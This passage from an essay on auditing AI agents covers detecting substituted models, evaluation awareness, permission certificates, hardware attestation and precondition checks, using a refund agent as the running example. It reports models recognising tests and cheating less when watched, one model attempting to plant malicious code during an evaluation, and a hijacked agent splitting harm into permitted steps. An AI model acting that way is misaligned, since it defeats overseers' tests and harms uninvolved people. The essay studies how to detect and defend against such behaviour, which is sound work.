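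Passing an audit in one period also doesn't show that the service will still be consistent later, as Zhang and colleagues warn about shadow APIs. A provider could run M1 during a quiet week and switch to a substitute when demand rises.

The audit doesn't cover the rest of the refund agent. The auditor sends prompts directly to M1's service, bypassing the shop's system prompt, tools, memory and router, so the agent could misapply the returns policy even if every answer in the audit came from M1. The payment company can't easily run the test on the agent itself, because it receives refund instructions rather than M1's prose. An auditor who had the agent's emails to customers would still need the full context in which M1 wrote each one to score it properly. Inferring the model from an agent's actions requires other methods.

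### Models with secret weights

API-TAIL can't be used on closed models such as Claude or GPT, because the auditor has no local copy to score the answers. Zhang, Zhang and Qin use a trusted endpoint instead, such as the developer's own service. Their system, IRIS, exploits the fact that language models are bad at being random. The auditor asks for random digits or short strings, and each model has its own habits. Let α be the share of the genuine model's answers that look atypical, q the share for a known substitute and f the share for the service under audit. The estimated fraction of substituted requests is then

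ρ̂ = (f − α) / (q − α).

If 1% of genuine answers, 61% of the substitute's answers and 7% of the service's answers look atypical, the estimated share of substituted answers is (7 − 1)/(61 − 1), or 10%. In simulated audits of 80 requests with models from a commercial marketplace, IRIS detected substitution 85% of the time on average when 30% of answers came from the substitute, and it raised false alarms in 1.7% of honest cases. The 85% average excludes 54 of the 272 pairs of models because their answers were too hard to tell apart. Many of those 54 pairs were closely related models.

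Miao and colleagues similarly ask each endpoint to choose from short lists of letters, numbers or colours, and compare how often it picks each option. An audit takes 250 requests and cost less than five cents for each of the four models they priced. But a request for a random colour doesn't look much like a customer's complaint, so a dishonest reseller could learn to send such questions to the genuine model.

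These tests are more useful for detecting a substitution by a reseller than one by the developer. If M1's developer changes the model behind its own service, the trusted endpoint changes too. An auditor could compare the service's current answers with those saved on the day of certification, but a difference might only mean that the developer had changed a setting.

A service can also run the right model with less reasoning than the customer paid for. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?*, test for this by sending the same puzzle twice in random order, once at the paid level of effort and once at a lower one. If the service treats both requests alike, each answer is equally likely to be the better one, and the paid answer would win seven decisive rounds in a row less than 1% of the time. The starting assumption is that the service is cheating, so a pass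 is evidence that it is not, whereas a pass in API-TAIL means only that the auditor found too little evidence of substitution.

In a controlled test, the method certified every honest service and 3.7% of the downgraded ones. The paper's conclusion that a pass shows the service delivered the paid effort in full is too strong, because a service that reduced "maximum" effort to "high" could still pass a comparison with "low". The auditor should compare the paid level with the one just below it, although the smaller difference would take more requests to detect.

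If the provider cooperates, an auditor can put a hidden signal in the text. Many closed services show a short summary of the model's reasoning next to its answer. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, put the signal in this summary, so that the answer itself hardly changes. Before the service launches, the auditor uses a secret key to choose a set of tokens for each model, about 30% of the vocabulary. The auditor also trains a small adapter that makes the model use its own set more often in summaries. Later, the auditor counts how many tokens in a summary belong to the claimed model's set and calculates

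Z = (C − μ) / σ,

where C is the count, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for genuine summaries of that length. A score that is too low suggests that another model wrote the summary.

With false alarms held at 1%, this method detected 97.5% to 100% of substitutions on average, depending on the subject. The main experiments used four small open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, so the method may not work as well on the much larger models that closed services offer. Rewriting the summaries using two languages reduced average detection to 79%. In the worst case, a substitute trained to imitate genuine summaries fooled the auditor 63% of the time.

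The signal identifies only the model that wrote the summary. M1's provider could use a cheaper model to decide whether to pay a refund, then have M1 summarise the reasons. Zhang, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that ruling this out would require a stronger link between answer and summary, or attestation from the provider's own servers.

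## Identifying the model inside a working agent

An auditor who can send prompts directly to M1's service can compare its answers with reference answers. A working agent provides much less text to compare, because the harness controls what M1 reads and turns many of its replies into tool calls. But the auditor can also see how M1 responds when a test fails or two instructions conflict. In coding agents, these responses can identify the model more than nine times out of ten if the auditor knows the harness and already has records of the model working in it.

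### Why a harness weakens text tests

If a customer asks the refund agent about a broken kettle, M1 receives the question along with the shop's system prompt, the tool descriptions, the earlier messages and an order record. Its reply may be only a call to the refund tool, with no prose to score.

Even when an agent produces prose, a tiny change in context can mislead a test that relies on text. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) changed only the system prompt of five small open models and kept their weights fixed, so any test result indicating a different model was a false alarm. Across three prompts, Model Equality Testing raised false alarms in 10 of 15 tests, and Zhu and colleagues' rank-based test did so in 8. Model Equality Testing raised a false alarm for three of the five models when the system prompt was just a single space.

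Conversation history can also make a test reject the genuine model. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) compared models' answers late in a long conversation with the same models' answers in fresh ones. For each of nine models, an equality test rejected the genuine model in 55% to 100% of repetitions. When asked for a random digit, Gemma-3-27B chose 3 in 94% of fresh conversations but 7 in 77% of long ones. Models also imitate the style of the text they continue. If one model answers the first four turns and another takes over, the second model's replies become measurably more like the first's.

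Tian's remedy gives the claimed model the same history. At each audited turn, the auditor sends the whole conversation to the official service a few times and ranks the audited reply among the reference replies that come back. In a test on two closed models, with four reference replies for each of four turns, the method detected 81% of substituted sessions and rejected 5.6% of honest ones. An audit of Claude Sonnet 5.5 cost about $0.45. But the shop would have to hand over complete conversations, and the main experiments covered only chat. A small pilot used an agent's prompt but never ran its tools.

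### Choices as a fingerprint

An action is a choice among a few options, so small changes in wording affect it less. With AgentProv, the auditor gives a model a request, such as scheduling a meeting, and several tools that could all do the job. The auditor shuffles the tools each time and records which one the model calls. The auditor repeats each of 20 such requests 50 times, then compares how often the service and a trusted copy chose each tool.

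This test distinguished all 630 pairs of 36 open models. In the experiment with changed system prompts, it raised one false alarm in 15 tests. It did much better than the text tests, although the sample is small and all five models had fewer than two billion parameters. Wang, Zhao and colleagues warn that a rejection doesn't prove that the model was substituted, because a service's configuration can also affect which tools a model prefers.

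In AgentProv, the auditor questions the model directly and supplies the tools. With a working agent, the auditor can instead use the order of the agent's actions. Oderinwale (2026), in *Agent trajectories as programs*, reduced public records of ten coding agents to sequences of actions, such as reading a file, editing it and running a test. Reading one file after another accounted for 60% of Claude 4's transitions between actions, for example. A classifier matched new records to the right agent 85.7% of the time. The ten agents used four different harnesses, so some of this accuracy comes from recognising the harness.

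Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, removed that complication by running 14 models in the same browser harness. They recorded only what a website could detect, such as clicks, scrolls, key presses and their timing. Their classifier's average F1 score, which penalises both missed and mistaken identifications, was between 73% and 79% on four sets of tasks, compared with about 7% for guessing. Its score for the most recognisable model was 96%.

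Evidence of this kind accumulates slowly. The average score was 27% after 10 recorded events and 72% after 100. The payment company may see only one refund instruction per conversation, so it would need many conversations or access to the shop's records.

### Three pairs of coding tasks

An auditor can get informative actions sooner by setting tasks that provoke them. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents LIDAR, a system for developers who run a coding agent on their own machine but rent the model from a remote service. These developers can keep the harness fixed and record every action, but they can't see which model the service is running.

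LIDAR uses three small tasks, each in two versions.

| Pair | Task | Normal version | Changed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERIFY | Fix a function that mishandles text made up only of spaces | The prompt doesn't mention testing | The prompt tells the agent to run the tests and report the result |
| RECOVER | Run the tests, fix a function that checks for even numbers, and confirm that the tests pass | The tests run normally | The first test run fails with a temporary error; later runs work |
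| RESOLVE | Make a function trim usernames and convert them to lowercase, without editing the tests | The tests agree with the instructions | One test requires the function to keep capital letters |

In one round of the normal VERIFY task, DeepSeek V4-Pro read the file, edited it and replied. Kimi K2.7 reread the edited file before finishing. MiniMax M3 also looked at related code and tests, and ran the tests successfully without being told to. An auditor who saw only the corrected function could easily miss these differences. In the changed version, the prompt tells the model to run the tests, so comparing the two versions shows both what a model does unprompted and how it responds to the instruction.

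An audit works as follows:

1. The auditor runs all six versions, each in a new session with a fresh copy of the files. The six records together form one sample.
2. Software translates the records into a common set of actions. A shell command that displays a file, for example, counts as reading it.
3. The software calculates 272 features. Of these, 144 describe behaviour in a particular version, such as whether the agent tested its last edit. The other 128 are averages and standard deviations across the six runs.
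4. The software compares the sample with stored references. These are 15 earlier samples for each listed model, which the auditor collected in the same harness from a source it trusts.
5. A separate detector decides whether the best match is good enough to accept.

The features keep the results of both versions as well as the difference between them, because the difference alone wouldn't distinguish a model that always rereads its edits from one that never does. Some features describe what the agent writes about its plans and results, so LIDAR doesn't rely entirely on actions.

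For a listed model c with n reference samples, a new sample x gets the score

s_c(x) = log[(1/n) Σᵢ exp(−dᵢ²(x) / 2t)],

where dᵢ(x) is the distance from x to reference i. Before measuring it, the software moves each reference three quarters of the way towards that model's average, which reduces the influence of unusual runs. The distance takes into account how much each feature normally varies between runs of the same model, and which features tend to vary together. A departure from a steady habit therefore counts for more than the same departure from an erratic one. The constant t, which Wang, Xie and colleagues set to 4, controls how quickly a reference's influence fades with distance.

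Suppose the squared distance is 8 to every reference for M1 and 24 to every reference for another model. The scores are −1 and −3, so M1 is the better match. The scores would differ by the same amount if the squared distances were 800 and 816, but then the sample would resemble neither model. The detector therefore checks both how close the best match is and how much better it scores than the others.

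An audit supports the service's claim if the detector accepts a match with the claimed model, and contradicts the claim if the detector accepts a match with a different model. If the detector accepts no match, the verdict is "unknown".

### Results for listed and unlisted models

Wang, Xie and colleagues tested 24 models from eight families in three harnesses: OpenCode, an interactive coding tool; OpenHands, a toolkit for building agents; and mini-swe-agent, a simple harness for benchmarks. The first two columns of results show the share of samples each method identified correctly with all 24 models listed. For the last three columns, they listed only 16 models, used four others to develop the detector, and kept the remaining four for the final test.

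| Harness | LIDAR, all models listed | Best text-based method | Listed models correctly accepted | Unlisted models wrongly accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 91.4% | 77.1% | 75.8% | 15.0% | 80.4% |
| OpenHands | 98.9% | 81.3% | 70.8% | 11.7% | 79.6% |
| mini-swe-agent | 96.3% | 66.7% | 73.0% | 12.3% | 80.3% |

Model Equality Testing was the best text-based method in all three harnesses. LIDAR's result for mini-swe-agent is particularly encouraging because Wang, Xie and colleagues chose the features and settings using the other two harnesses and did not change them for this one.

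Balanced accuracy averages how often the system accepts a listed model under its correct name and how often it rejects an unlisted one. A detector that rejected everything would score 50%, so 80% is useful but far from conclusive.

The harder step seems to be deciding whether to accept a match. In OpenHands, LIDAR almost always ranked the right model first when all 24 were listed, but in the second test it failed to accept the correct match for 29% of samples from listed models. Most of these failures were probably "unknown" verdicts rather than misidentifications. So in OpenHands, an "unknown" verdict is much weaker evidence against a service than a contradiction.

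### When an audit fails to support the claim

Suppose an auditor checks 10,000 services that all claim to run listed models, and 5% of them secretly run an unlisted one. With the OpenCode figures, a single audit of each service would give these results on average:

| Result | 9,500 honest services | 500 services with an unlisted substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the claim | 7,204 | 0 to 75 |
| Fails to support the claim | 2,296 | 425 to 500 |

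The right-hand column contains ranges because LIDAR wrongly accepts 15% of samples from unlisted models, or 75 out of 500. If it matches them all with the claimed model, 75 dishonest services pass. If it matches them all with other listed models, none do. The probability of substitution after a failed audit is therefore between

425 / (425 + 2,296) ≈ 16% and 500 / (500 + 2,296) ≈ 18%.

An auditor who accused every failing service of substitution would be wrong more than four times out of five. A supporting verdict is more informative because it lowers the probability of substitution from 5% to about 1% or less.

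These results depend heavily on how common unlisted substitutes are in the market. If substitutes were as common as failed fingerprint tests were among the shadow APIs Zhang and colleagues studied (11 of 24), substitution would account for 75% to 78% of failed audits. A failed audit should therefore raise much more suspicion of substitution when the shop buys M1 from an anonymous reseller than when it buys from M1's developer.

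Making the detector stricter reduces false acceptances but also rejects more samples from listed models. In one stricter variant, averaged over OpenCode and OpenHands, LIDAR wrongly accepted 2.5% of samples from unlisted models and correctly accepted only 58.8% of those from listed ones. If 5% of services used substitutes, about 11% of failed audits would come from substitution, while a service that passed would have at most a 0.2% chance of using a substitute. The stricter setting suits an auditor who wants reliable passes and has another way to investigate failures.

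### Repeating the audit

Repeating an audit helps only if the auditor has a sensible rule for combining the results. If the auditor ran a LIDAR audit every month and acted on the first failure, it would act against about 96% of honest services within a year, assuming the audits were independent.

The auditor could instead run five audits and investigate only if at least four fail to support the claim. If the audits' errors are independent, this rule would flag about 1.4% of honest services and at least 84% of those with an unlisted substitute. If 5% of services used such substitutes, between 76% and 79% of the flagged services would actually use one, compared with 16% to 18% after one failed audit.

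The auditor doesn't have to fix the number of tests in advance. Zhang and colleagues also simulated their IRIS audit with two stopping rules, which check the evidence after each query and end the audit when it is decisive. In audits of up to 200 queries, the rules wrongly flagged 0.45% and 2.35% of honest services. An auditor could apply similar rules to LIDAR samples, but each sample takes six agent runs.

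All these calculations for LIDAR assume that its errors are independent, given the model actually in use. That may not be true, because some models could be consistently harder to recognise than others. In the worst case, LIDAR would recognise 76% of honest services every time and the rest never. If its errors on substitutes were equally consistent, five audits would provide no more information than one.

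The evidence on unlisted models is particularly thin because the final test included only four. If each model supplied 15 samples, the 15% error rate in OpenCode corresponds to 9 of 60, and all nine errors could have come from a single model that LIDAR accepted 60% of the time. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that one model, Seed 2.0 Lite, was consistently hard to recognise as unknown. When they left it off the list, their classifier did worse than chance at detecting it as unknown on three of the four sets of tasks, even though on one set it recognised Seed 2.0 Lite better than any other model when it was listed.

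Old references can also make every audit fail for the same reason. In their study of reasoning effort, Zhang and colleagues found that the gap between effort levels on official services varied between dates about two weeks apart. Tian's test rejected 3 of 24 honest sessions when the references were two to four days newer than the replies. If M1's developer openly updated M1 in November, five December audits that used October references could all wrongly suggest substitution. The auditor could guard against this by running the genuine M1 through the same tasks alongside each audit. These runs would also show how often LIDAR fails to recognise M1 in particular.

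Combining several conversations can help to check an agent's prompt as well as its model. White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, trained a system to judge whether two conversations came from the same model with the same system prompt. For prompts the system had never seen, its AUC, the probability that a matching pair scores higher than a non-matching one, rose from 0.77 with one pair of conversations to 0.94 with 50 conversations per agent. An assessor could hold several conversations with the refund agent as a customer on the day of certification and again in December, and compare the two sets. A difference might reveal a rewritten prompt even if M1 was still running.

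### Unknown harnesses and mixed models

LIDAR needs separate references for each harness, and Wang, Xie and colleagues have not tested it with an unknown harness. Results for browser agents suggest that it would probably do badly in one. When Lugoloobi and colleagues trained and tested a classifier on six models in the same harness, its average F1 score was 80% to 83%. When they tested it in a different harness, the score fell to between 10% and 21%, about what guessing would achieve. Training on both harnesses raised it to between 74% and 81%.

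Oderinwale found a similar effect in coding agents, using a measure of difference that runs from 0 for identical patterns of action to 1 for patterns with nothing in common. The same model in two harnesses differed by 0.533, about as much as different generations of the same model family (0.518). The harness comparison is somewhat extreme, because one harness made the model follow a fixed procedure. Still, an auditor who didn't know that the shop had changed its harness could easily conclude that it had changed its model. With an attestation of the harness's code, the auditor would know which references to use.

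The same measure gave only 0.250 for a model and a smaller one trained on records of the larger model's work. A cheap model trained to work like M1 could therefore be one of the hardest substitutes to detect.

LIDAR also doesn't cover agents that use several models, because it assumes that one model produces the whole sample. Such agents are already in use and need not involve any deception. GitHub's *Copilot CLI auto model selection routes based on task* (2026) describes a setting in its coding agent that chooses a model to suit the task. The refund agent's router does something similar, so the correct identification might be M1 for one step and a cheaper model for the next.

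Separating the models' contributions could be hard, because a model that takes over a task picks up its predecessor's habits. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) switched models partway through sequences of shopping, travel and search tasks. A small model that normally searched with short product queries wrote more detailed ones after receiving a larger model's history. The larger model mentioned checking its work less often after receiving the small model's history. Replacing the history with a summary greatly reduced these effects. If coding agents behave similarly, a cheap model that continued M1's work might check its edits much as M1 does, and edit checking is one of the habits that LIDAR measures.

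Deliberate imitation can defeat behavioural fingerprints, so a match is weaker evidence when the provider has a strong motive to deceive.

The refund agent doesn't write code, so an assessor would need different tasks and new references. One pair of tasks could make the order lookup time out once, and another could include a tool description that contradicts the returns policy. LIDAR's accuracy on coding tasks doesn't show how well these would work. The assessor could instead connect a standard coding harness to M1's service and run LIDAR as it is, but this would identify only the model that answers coding requests, and a service that chooses models by task might send refund requests to a different model.

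Even correctly identifying M1 would confirm only one part of the effective agent. The prompt, tools, memory and harness could still differ from the certified ones. In Lee and colleagues' chemistry tests, the harness greatly affected GPT-5.2's safety.

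## Checking the agent's conduct against its declaration

Suppose the payment company has established that the refund agent in use is identical to the certified one, including its prompt and memory. The certified rate of wrong payouts still comes from a test, and the agent may act differently with real customers. Premise 6 assumes that it acts the same. Recent evidence on this is mixed, so it makes sense to check the agent's conduct both before and during deployment.

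### Models that recognise a test

When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of runs that it might be under evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can do this too.

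The 96% figure shows that the thought was very common in that test. It doesn't show how often the model has the same thought in ordinary use, or whether it then acts differently. Let s be the share of conversations in which M1 suspects a test, a its rate of wrong payouts when it does, and b its rate when it doesn't. The overall rate is

p = s·a + (1 − s)·b.

Suppose a is 0.5% and b is 5%. If M1 suspects a test in 96% of the assessor's conversations, p is 0.68% and the agent passes. If it suspects a test in only 10% of conversations with real customers, p is 4.55% in use. But if M1 is equally suspicious of real customers, or if its suspicions make no difference to payouts, the test result also applies in use. A longer test of the same kind would help very little, because only about 12 of every 300 conversations provide information about b.

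*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) centres on the difference between noticing a test and behaving differently in one. Anthropic scored transcripts of its automated audits using tools that read a model's internal states. In 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the scores linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model, compared with 32% to 36% for three other Claude models. The paper objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of the size or direction of the effect on behaviour. A relying party needs to know both to correct a test score.

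In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat, with or without a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, while its predecessor's rate hardly changed (57% and 53%). The work covered a single environment and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

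Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the opposite direction. They compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, both in safety tests and in similar situations in real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose changed its success rate substantially, and the direction of the change depended on whether the stated purpose was correct.

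These results may be compatible. The line in the first experiment mentioned "agent behaviour", which strongly hints at the objective, so Fable may have responded to that hint and not to being tested. The models also differed. In any case, a certified error rate could be too high or too low, and an assessor can't correct it without comparing the agent's conduct in both settings.

An assessor can't solve the problem by discarding conversations in which the model mentions a test. Apollo Research, which evaluates models for scheming, found such mentions in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol and 43% from a GPT-5.5 checkpoint. Forkast quotes Apollo's warning that the lower figure is not clearly an improvement. A model could notice tests just as often but mention them less.

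Misconduct in a test deserves more weight than good conduct. During one of UK AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software used by real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad conduct as important evidence even when the model thinks it is in a simulation, because it can be wrong about that.

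More realistic tests should narrow the gap. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, its coding agent, though the model's system card still lists awareness of evaluation as a limitation. The refund agent's assessor could similarly replay real complaints from the shop's records. The payment company can do even better by having a person check a random sample of refunds the agent has already made, since M1 then has no test to detect. The company pays for any mistakes, but it can probably afford them at $50 each.

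### Permissions and skills

Ordinary code can enforce some declarations regardless of what the model infers about its situation. In *A2AS*, the software that loads an agent also loads its behaviour certificate, then checks the agent's tool calls and requests for files or other resources against it. Any action the certificate doesn't permit is a breach. If the refund agent's certificate listed only the order lookup and refunds of up to $50, the software would stop a hijacked M1 from sending email.

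Like Qin and colleagues' boundary, it would not stop wrong payouts under $50. One of the framework's examples has a similar gap. An attacker hides an instruction in an invoice, and a finance assistant replaces the supplier's bank account number with the attacker's. A certificate that limits the assistant to reading prevents it from scheduling the payment. But without breaching the certificate, the assistant can still give the wrong number to the employee who schedules it. *A2AS* adds a written policy that calls for a human to confirm bank details, but the policy goes into the model's context, so it works only if the model follows it.

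*A2AS* reports no test results, and it warns that a misconfigured certificate can create a false sense of security. If the shop mistakenly set the refund limit at $500, the software would enforce that limit.

Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) presents AgentTrust, which tests whether an agent keeps to the skills it declares. The declaration is an agent card, a structured document that other agents read to decide where to send work. Red Hat's example is a weather agent whose only declared skill is looking up current conditions. AgentTrust reads the card and generates three kinds of test request. The last column gives possible examples for the refund agent.

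| Request | Weather agent | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Within the declared skill | "What's the weather in Paris?" | A refund for a kettle that arrived broken |
| Clearly outside it | Schedule a meeting for tomorrow | Book a flight |
| Near miss | How much snow fell in Boston last winter | Whether the kettle's warranty covers a new lid |

A language model scores each reply from 0 to 1 for compliance. If the auditor has access to the agent's internals, AgentTrust also examines a trace of its tool calls. Requests within the declared skill show which tools the agent normally uses, and another model checks whether those tools fit the card. The trace can then change the score:

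- Use of an undeclared tool reduces the agent's entire trust score to zero, even if it happens only once.
- If the agent normally calls a tool for a certain kind of request but answers from the model's own knowledge, that reply scores zero.
- Use of a declared tool on a request outside the agent's scope halves the score for that reply.
- Tool failures don't count, because they reflect the reliability of the service behind the tool.

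The trace is most useful when the agent's actions don't match its words. An agent might politely refuse a request after calling an undeclared tool, and a test of the text alone would give it a high score.

The penalty for declared tools seems too crude for the refund agent. If a customer asks about a warranty, M1 may reasonably look up the order before explaining that it can't help, and this would halve its score. But refunding an order that doesn't qualify involves the right tools, so the trace would contain no violation. The judging model might also miss the mistake, since an agent card needn't include the returns policy.

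Red Hat acknowledges that the judge may share the agent's weaknesses, and that a short test may never exercise a rarely used tool. Each test is also a single request, and M1 could easily recognise some of them as tests, since few customers would ask a shop's refund desk to book a flight.

| | *A2AS* behaviour certificate | AgentTrust |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer declares | Permitted tools, files and commands | Skills |
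| What the software observes | Actions during real use | Replies and tool calls during a test |
| What counts as a breach | An action outside the permissions | Acting outside the declared skills, or skipping the tool a skill normally uses |
| What happens next | The software blocks the action | The score falls |

The shop could combine the two methods by running AgentTrust before release to find where M1 oversteps, then using a certificate to block whatever ordinary code can recognise.

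### Platform evidence and action records

Neither method establishes whether the software that reports the agent's actions is genuine. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, proposes pairing each action record with a hardware-rooted attestation of the platform. The record is a signed entry of what the agent did, who or what authorised it, and the outcome. Sokolov compares the record to a logbook written by the crew, and the attestation to a sealed flight recorder.

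The platform binds the two by signing its measurements together with a digest of the outcome and a fresh nonce, roughly

Q = Sign_AK(measurements, H(outcome), n).

Nobody can later attach a different outcome to Q without invalidating it. A reviewer then judges the action and the platform separately. The action is authorised, unauthorised or, if the record is incomplete, indeterminate. The platform is attested if its measurements match the reference values, contested if they don't, and expired if the evidence is out of date. All nine combinations are possible, and the table shows them for a refund agent that may pay up to $50 on its own authority.

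| | Attested | Contested | Expired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised | M1 requests $40 | A substitute model requests $40 | A $40 request arrives with last week's evidence |
| Unauthorised | M1 requests $80 without approval | A substitute requests $80 without approval | An $80 request arrives without approval and with last week's evidence |
| Indeterminate | M1 requests $80, and the record of approval is incomplete | A substitute does the same | The same request arrives with last week's evidence |

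An attested platform can therefore carry out an unauthorised action, as when the genuine M1 requests $80, and a platform that fails attestation can carry out an authorised one, as when a substitute requests $40. Sokolov considers an authorised action on a contested platform the most interesting failure, because the action record shows no violation and only the hardware evidence reveals the problem. The genuine agent requesting too much is probably the greater risk to the payment company, since a passed attestation might make its staff less careful.

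Sokolov tested the binding on a software emulation of a TPM, a chip that stores and signs measurements. The verifier gave the right platform verdict for a good state, a changed model measurement and a replayed report, and it rejected a forged outcome. Every action was authorised, so the experiment covered only the top row of the table. The "model measurement" was a made-up digest, not the hash of an actual model. The experiment shows that the protocol can work, but not that it would be secure on real hardware.

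Even the best combined verdict, "authorised, attested", doesn't show whether an order qualifies, which is what the payment company most wants to know. If M1 requests $40 for an order that doesn't qualify, it still gets that verdict because the request is within its authority and the platform is genuine. To catch this mistake, the verifier would need evidence about the order.

### Proof of preconditions

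*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) bases its whole system on evidence of that kind. It argues that before allowing a prescription for a controlled drug, institutions require a verified patient record, a check for drug interactions and a valid licence, each from an independent source, but don't monitor the doctor's reasoning. Similarly, an AI agent could plan freely but have no power to carry out a high-risk action by itself.

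The main example is an agent that has finished a software feature and wants to release it to customers:

1. The agent declares its intent to a central hub. The hub returns a random identifier for this request and a list of the evidence it needs.
2. The agent collects signed statements from three services: one that runs the software's tests, one that records code reviews and one that scans for security flaws. Each statement includes the identifier and an expiry time.
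3. The hub checks the signatures, identifiers and expiry times, and makes sure that no statement is missing.
4. A fixed rule allows the release only if the tests passed, they cover at least 80% of the code, two reviewers approved it, no review comments remain open, and the scan found no critical or high-severity flaws.
5. The hub carries out the release, or gives the agent a narrow permission to do so, and logs the decision with its evidence.

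The rule applies no matter who requests the release. If somebody replaced the agent's model overnight, the release would still need passing tests and two approvals. This is the main advantage over certifying the agent, because the payment company could enforce a precondition without settling any of the six premises. An agent that behaves well only in tests can't get around the rule either, since it can't forge the other services' signatures.

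The sample statement from the testing service records that the tests passed, but not which version of the code was tested. Unless the hub ties its identifier to one version, an agent could have one version tested, show reviewers a second and release a third. To fix this, every statement should include a digest of the tested code, and the hub should compare that digest with the digest of the code it releases.

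The approach also moves some of the identity problem to the services that sign statements. The hub can verify that the testing service signed a statement but not that the statement is true, so somebody has to make sure that each service is genuine and well run. When a precondition is a calculation, such as a drug dose, Salfeld-Nebgen lets the agent run approved code and prove that it did so. The proof refers to a registered code hash, so that calculation still depends on attestation.

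Harm spread over several permitted actions is a more serious problem. Suppose a hijacked agent sets out to expose customers' addresses over three releases. The first adds addresses to an error log, the second lets outside contractors read the log, and the third keeps its contents for a year instead of a week. Each release passes its tests and security scan, and two reviewers approve each change because it looks small and has a plausible purpose. The hub would then have complete, valid evidence for all three releases, even though together they expose the addresses. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that the model doesn't prevent an agent from splitting a harmful goal into legitimate steps, and suggests human review of unusual patterns.

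The hub also issues a signed receipt for each completed action, which a later rule can require. For example, the shop could require a receipt for a privacy review before allowing a change to who can read a log. But this only works if someone has foreseen the dangerous combination, as with the contracts for an agent's parts.

Harm from many small actions is easier to limit when it can be added up. With a cap of $50 per refund, a thousand wrong refunds could cost $50,000. If the payment company also attests the day's running total, and the rule blocks any refund that would take it above $2,000, the day's loss can't exceed $2,000 whatever the agent does. The total has to be updated with every approval, or two requests that arrive together could both be checked against the old total. Harm from disclosing personal data can't be added up this way, because two facts that are harmless separately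 can be harmful together.

For the refund agent, the courier could sign the delivery status, the shop's order system could sign the purchase date, and the payment company could sign a statement that no earlier refund was made. These signatures would prevent many wrong payouts. But no independent authority can easily confirm that a kettle arrived broken, so M1 would still have to judge the customer's account. Collecting three signatures for every $15 refund might also take more effort than it saves, and Salfeld-Nebgen recommends the approach for high-stakes actions, not routine ones. Requiring proof of preconditions is better than relying on the agent's identity wherever a trusted source can supply the deciding fact. For the remaining decisions, the payment company still needs evidence of how well this agent judges claims.

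### What a clean record supports

The agent's own record is the obvious source of that evidence. Suppose a person checks 300 randomly chosen refund decisions and finds no wrong payouts. As with 300 clean test conversations, the 95% upper bound on the error rate p is about 1%. It is the value at which (1 − p)³⁰⁰, the chance of a clean record, falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1.0%.

For n decisions, the bound is roughly 3/n. The payment company would need about 3,000 clean decisions to get below 0.1%, and about 30,000 to get below 0.01%. Even a true rate of 1% may be too high for a busy agent, since an agent making 1,000 decisions a day would make ten wrong payouts daily.

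The calculation requires independent decisions. If the 300 came from 30 basic stories with ten rewordings each, and M1 always treated the rewordings of a story alike, the company would have only 30 independent observations and a bound of about 9.5%. Fraud can create the same problem, because customers who discover a successful trick will share it.

The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the record. Let w be the share of future cases of a kind that the record doesn't include. The company knows nothing about M1's error rate on those, so the overall bound is

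p ≤ (1 − w) × 1% + w.

If one case in five is new, the bound rises to 20.8%. The real rate would probably be much lower, but the clean record can't show that. A test record has this weakness whenever M1 handles test cases differently from real refunds. A random sample of real refunds avoids the problem until the customers or the agent change.

The bound that a clean record supports also depends on how reliably the monitor catches mistakes. If the monitor has an independent 50% chance of catching each wrong payout, 300 decisions without an alarm support a bound of 2%, not 1%. If it can't recognise a certain kind of mistake at all, a clean record of any length provides no bound on that kind.

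Zhong and Zhu (2026), in *AI Harness*, make this point precisely for a harness that sees a model's proposed action and then decides what to do with it. They conclude that a harness can certify only the distinctions its interface preserves. Let y be what the harness observes and a the action the model proposes. Several situations x may be consistent with both, and each has a set S(x, a) of responses that would be safe. A harness without memory can guarantee safety only if, for every possible pair (y, a), at least one response belongs to all of those sets:

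⋂ₓ S(x, a) ≠ ∅.

Suppose the payment company's monitor sees only that M1 proposes to pay $40. Paying is wrong if the order doesn't qualify for a refund, and refusing is wrong if it does. The monitor can't tell which case it is in, and no response is right in both, so no software could make it enforce the returns policy. Holding every request for a person to decide may count as safe, but then the agent never completes a refund.

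Zhong and Zhu produced the same effect in an experiment with a language model and several back-end systems. With full information, their harness completed the tasks in all 428 episodes with no safety violations. Without information about which back end was right, it again had no violations but completed no tasks, because waiting was the only response that was safe in every case. Violation counts alone would not distinguish a useful agent from one that does nothing.

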